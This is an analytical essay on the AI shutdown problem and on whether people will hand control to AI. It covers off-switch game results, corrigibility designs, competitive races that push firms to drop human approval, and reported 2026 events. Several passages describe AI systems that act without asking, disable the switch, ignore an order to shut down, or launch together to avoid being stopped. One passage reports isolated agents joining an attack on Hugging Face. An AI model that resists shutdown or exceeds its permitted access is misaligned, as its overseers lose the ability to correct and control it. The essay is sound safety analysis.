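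Pinker would expect testing to catch a sign error, and it often would. But Carey points out that mistaken starting beliefs can do the same damage and are harder to spot. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify even if the rest of the system is faulty.

Neth makes a similar point about the robot's starting beliefs. Researchers turned to uncertainty about the objective because nobody knows how to write down the right one. But once a robot allows for human error, whether it defers depends on how likely it initially thought each value of *U* was, and the right probabilities are presumably just as hard to write down.

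He also doubts that every robot would want to learn what people think. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The theorem can fail for a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because the evidence might mislead it, or for one that isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly. Deferring also requires the robot to do what the human decides, and a robot could learn her decision and then ignore it.

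Neth grants that a robot might still defer most of the time. That would be good enough for booking a hotel, but it is much less comforting if a single failure could do permanent damage. Pinker and Russell disagree about that kind of failure.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original game gives the human all the information she needs. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking. In their example, she wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the robot knows whether its code is of the old or new type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

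| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They can average 1.75 if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that any code it asks about is new, so she can refuse it on the machine where it would do the most harm.

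Giving the human more information can make the robot ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always asked if she could see only the first digit of the version number. If she could see the whole number, it ran one type of code without asking, because her better information let them divide the decisions more finely.

The difficulty disappears if she has all the robot's information, or if the robot can give her all of it. That is easy with two types of code, but much harder with a system that has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The robot in these examples is helping her when it doesn't ask, but she may find it hard to distinguish from Carey's faulty robot, which doesn't ask either.

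### More rounds and more robots

In the original game, the robot makes only one decision, so it gives up no later ones by shutting down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds in which to find something better, so instead of shutting down it sits idle for the rest of the round and then proposes another action. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because an order to shut down then means that the human has nothing better for the robot to do.

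Asking permission also takes up the human's time. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be almost useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking, although it may still stop when told. Freedman and Gleave think this could be safe enough to prevent the worst outcomes, but a useful robot will give people fewer chances to object.

Agrawal and colleagues found that AI systems that would each wait for human approval when alone may not wait when together. In their example, two systems each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop both. Each system values its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48. Alone, each slightly prefers to ask the manager first, which is worth 0.49. Together, both launch without asking, because a system that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign. Both would ask if the value of running both campaigns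 were the sum of their separate values, but the campaigns share a budget, which changes the result.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn about *U* only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

### Designs that put the switch first

Designers can't fix all this by making a robot extremely unsure of what its owner wants, because a robot with no idea can't pick an action worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Thorstad calls this sort of loss a "safety tax" and thinks technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high one.

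Some newer proposals rely less on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a system that ranks deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch above doing its task well. A strict ranking holds however much the system could gain by interfering with the switch, unlike a fixed penalty for interfering. The paper includes a proof that this works in a single round of Garber's game, and a limit on the chance of failure over many rounds if the system has learned its values imperfectly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. These designs come closer to what Carey wanted, though engineers would still have to get a real system to learn what counts as deference.

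### What the game means for the switch-off claim

The hotel assistant can have a reason to accept shutdown however capable it is. This makes it a counterexample to the impression the coffee argument can leave, that any sufficiently capable machine will resist being switched off. Thorstad lists the game among the results used to argue against the view that shutdown is hard. The game also gives some support to Pinker's view that a capable machine need not preserve itself.

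But the assistant accepts shutdown because its designers had it pursue its owner's good while leaving it unsure what that was, and because it believes she seldom refuses without good reason. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rule the game assumes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents in practice mostly treat their goals as settled, which would make them like the robot that gains nothing by waiting. The paper also acknowledges AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival idea that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference stable. The shutdown tests on language models don't settle the matter, because a model that stops when clearly told to may be unsure what people want or may just be following the latest instruction.

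The switch-off claim is also about people, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a robot would leave the switch working, not whether anyone would press it in time. The human in their game hears about the plan in advance, knows what it is worth to her and can refuse without penalty. Real operators may find out that a plan is harmful only when it is well under way, and by then they may depend on the system too much to turn it off readily.

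## Why people might hand over control anyway

Pinker is predicting what people will do, so his claim depends on what they stand to gain by delegating to AI. Even sensible people can delegate too much. Human approval takes time and money, and a firm or army that does without it can overtake one that keeps it. Each new delegation looks safe because the previous one went well. Eventually, people rely on the system so heavily that turning it off would hurt them.

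### What human approval costs

Having people check an AI's work costs a firm money and delays the work. These burdens are small if the system makes three decisions a day but large if it makes thousands an hour. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labour to become too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to oversee closely. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so a growing firm could run short of reviewers long before it ran short of AI. Kulveit and colleagues think companies that keep strict human oversight may become unable to compete.

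Russell described this pressure from the loser's side in the Future of Life Institute conversation. He compared a human chief executive facing an AI-run competitor to the Iraqi forces in the first Gulf War, who could not respond because the US Army made decisions so much faster. Pinker objected that such analogies assume smarter systems will compete with us. That is a fair reply to stories about machines fighting people, but a company run by AI competes because its owners want it to.

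Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each earns 10 while a person approves everything its AI does. A firm that drops approval can cut its prices and take 7 from a rival that keeps it, but it also has accidents that cost it 3 on average. These numbers are invented, as an illustration:

| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
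| Firm A drops approval | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

A earns more by dropping approval whatever B does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if B keeps approval, and 7 instead of 3 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop approval and earn 7, although both would prefer the 10 they earned before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms make this choice knowing exactly what the accidents will cost them.

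The firms would keep approval if the payoffs were different. A firm that drops approval gains 7 and loses 3, so a regulator could stop it with a fine of more than 4. Accidents would also deter the firm if they cost it more than 7, and Pinker's argument that unsafe products are bad products amounts to the claim that accidents usually will cost that much. Liability can help when accidents harm outsiders. If each firm's accidents do 12 of damage in total and the courts make the firm pay for all of it, both firms will keep approval.

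But liability works badly for catastrophes. A firm can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to make it pay. The law might therefore give firms good reason to prevent ordinary accidents but much less reason to prevent the worst ones.

Firms also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each will keep approval until the other drops it, and then drop it for good. The first to drop approval earns 14 for a year and 7 in every later year, instead of a steady 10. It ends up worse off if it values each year's earnings at more than 4/7, or about 57 percent, of the previous year's. But the threat of retaliation works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. A firm can easily see whether its rival employs reviewers, but it has a much harder time seeing whether they read what they approve.

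### Races

In the two-firm example, the accidents are survivable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI, in which an accident is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. Each team's skill level is random, between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

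Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and that win is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

and the teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the figure is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces it to zero.

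If the two bitter rivals know their own skill levels, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because weaker teams take bigger risks to make up for their lack of skill. The chance is also two thirds if they know each other's skill levels, because a leader with a close rival could lose by being careful.

Pinker could reply that a team doesn't get ahead by skimping on safety, since nobody will buy a car without brakes. This is a good reply for faults that customers notice. But customers mostly notice human approval as a delay, so removing it can make the product look better.

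*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to war. In its story, military leaders estimate that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, and that holding back would bring a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of everything may accept the 10 percent risk. Their choice depends mostly on the 99 percent estimate, though. If autonomy reduced the chance of defeat only from 50 percent to 45, a 10 percent chance of losing control would far outweigh the benefit. The leaders would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to do so.

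### Small steps and growing dependence

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines how delegation might proceed inside a company. At first, people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they stop checking to save time. An AI that has spent a year making good advertisements from detailed instructions gets a vaguer order to produce a new campaign. To carry out such open-ended orders, it may need to spend the company's money, direct other AIs and decide who gets or loses a job.

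In this scenario, people base each decision to give the system more control on its track record, but even a clean record leaves room for many serious errors. If a system has made 1,000 independent decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, it would make about 3,000 serious errors in a million decisions. The system also earned its record with narrower powers than it is about to receive.

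Pinker expects small failures to teach people where to stop. But Paul Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that if people are good at fixing small failures, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". They would learn to prevent the faults they had seen, and their success would encourage them to delegate more.

Christiano also expected dependence on AI to make it hard to turn back. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared large-scale delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the workforce could stop them if they tried to reverse the change. Hendrycks adds that AIs may become part of power grids and financial systems. Even if the AIs didn't resist being shut down, people would hesitate to do it because of the disruption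 it would cause.

Russell thinks the fossil fuel industry shows that something like this has already happened. He borrowed the example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who treats a corporation as an algorithm that maximises a badly chosen objective, such as quarterly profits. People work as parts of the algorithm, and their wishes about the future have little effect. Russell says that people warned of the danger a hundred years ago, but that the industry outwitted everybody else.

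Pinker offered a simpler explanation: "people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source", and nobody has had to pay for the damage to others. He is right that this explains the facts without any superintelligent entity. But it is awkward for his claim that humans will never cede AI the means for catastrophe, because in his explanation sensible people keep doing something they know is harmful, since each of them benefits and much of the harm falls on others. Pinker also pointed out that people in the 1970s worried about running out of petroleum, when the real problem was having too much. That is a fair reason to distrust any detailed story about the future, including stories about AI races.

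Russell's other example was social media. Besides citing LeCun's admission that Facebook had once optimised for clicks, he pointed out that such simple algorithms already choose what billions of people read and watch every day. In his view, they learn to manipulate people without even knowing that people exist. Companies could give these algorithms power over public debate without ever deciding to, just by letting them choose the next item on each person's screen.

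### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, other states could end up in the same position.

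Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to restrain firms, and voters may fail to restrain governments, because influence runs in both directions. Firms can use their profits from AI to lobby against limits on it, much as tobacco companies spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes. Supporting people who no longer earn wages can also create new weaknesses. If a state does this by taxing AI profits, it gains economic power over its citizens at the same time as they lose their economic power over it.

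*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) disputes that this would end with humanity as a whole losing power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who will be people, and competition gives them no obvious reason to let AIs own property. A small group of people might therefore end up with almost all the power, which would be bad but would still leave humans in control. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control. They could negotiate repeatedly and ask truthful AI advisers where the process was heading. Because the process would be gradual, people could also deal with problems as they emerged.

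These are good objections to the idea that everybody loses power, but they give Pinker's argument little support. The essay predicts that people will do almost none of the work or decision-making, and says that handing decisions to AI could be very good if its aims match ours. Most of the essay's reassurance depends on researchers having ensured that match. Pinker's argument requires people to hold back when researchers haven't, and the essay accepts that competition would then make things much harder.

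Jedlička's objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) helps Pinker more. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so the society in their scenario moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that this is unlike the history of technology, in which people have organised, resisted and changed course, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

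Opposition could change the payoffs in the two-firm example, since strikes, boycotts and new laws make delegation more expensive. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes and protests but expect AI to weaken them. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

### Pinker's answer about institutions

In the conversation Walker hosted, Pinker answered the race objection by saying that institutions constrain the many people needed to build an advanced system. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone fanatic will build one. But Pinker was describing the ordinary "constraints and demands" on a company, which include keeping up with rivals. Connecting a finished system to a company's accounts also takes far fewer people than building it.

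Pinker also advises building AIs as tools rather than agents. A tool waits for somebody to use it, so a firm that followed this advice would still have the expense of human approval. It could bear that expense if a regulator made its competitors do the same. Pinker's answer is therefore much stronger for firms within one country than for rival states, which have no regulator above them.

### What armies and firms have done so far

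The clearest military evidence comes from the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, so this rate doesn't show how long each review took, but it does show the pressure on reviewers.

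One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. If so, the people involved had delegated much of the work of choosing targets but kept the right to refuse, which protects people only if reviewers have the time and information to use it.

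Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). An appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The government may have only wanted to make its own rules, and its refusal doesn't show that it planned to remove human approval. But the episode shows that insisting on limits can seriously hurt a company, as the race argument predicts.

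States have shown some restraint over nuclear weapons. In November 2024, according to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Their statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections, and Biden left office two months later. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that wording doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

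Firms are delegating quickly too. In September 2026, coding agents adapted factoring software and ran it on idle machines to break two records, as PostQuantum.com (September 2026) describes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Google said in April that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, but that engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, by the account of Decrypt (October 2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

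Pinker can fairly cite Google as a company that has kept people involved despite fierce competition. However, the 88 percent figure covers changes that *needed* a person, so it may reflect what the AI couldn't yet do more than Google's caution. A better test will be whether Google still requires human approval when human help no longer improves the code and approval only slows the work.

### Whether limited powers add up

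These organisations have given AI limited powers for particular purposes, and none has knowingly handed it the means for catastrophe. Pinker could accept all of this and still expect people to stop before that point. Many limited powers also don't necessarily combine into a catastrophic one. For example, a million systems that can only write advertisements can't launch a missile, even by working together.

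But limited systems can fail together. Suppose ten firms use AI to run a country's electricity, payments and transport, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten run the same model, and a shared flaw has a 1 percent chance of disabling it that year, the chance rises to 1 percent. Christiano expects the worst failure of this kind to come when a society is already weak, for example during a war or after a natural disaster.

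Automated systems can also trigger one another. In the war story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, several countries automate retaliation because they fear a surprise attack. One system then reacts to an attack that never happened, and the others respond faster than anybody can intervene. No government in the story chose to let an AI start a world war. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and an automated system might not have.

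Agents may combine their powers without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Pinker's claim that people will withhold the means for catastrophe is most convincing where a catastrophe would require one decision that people can recognise and guard, such as a nuclear launch. It is much less convincing where the danger would come from many systems whose owners each had a good reason to delegate control to AI, because nobody would ever have to decide whether to hand over all of them.
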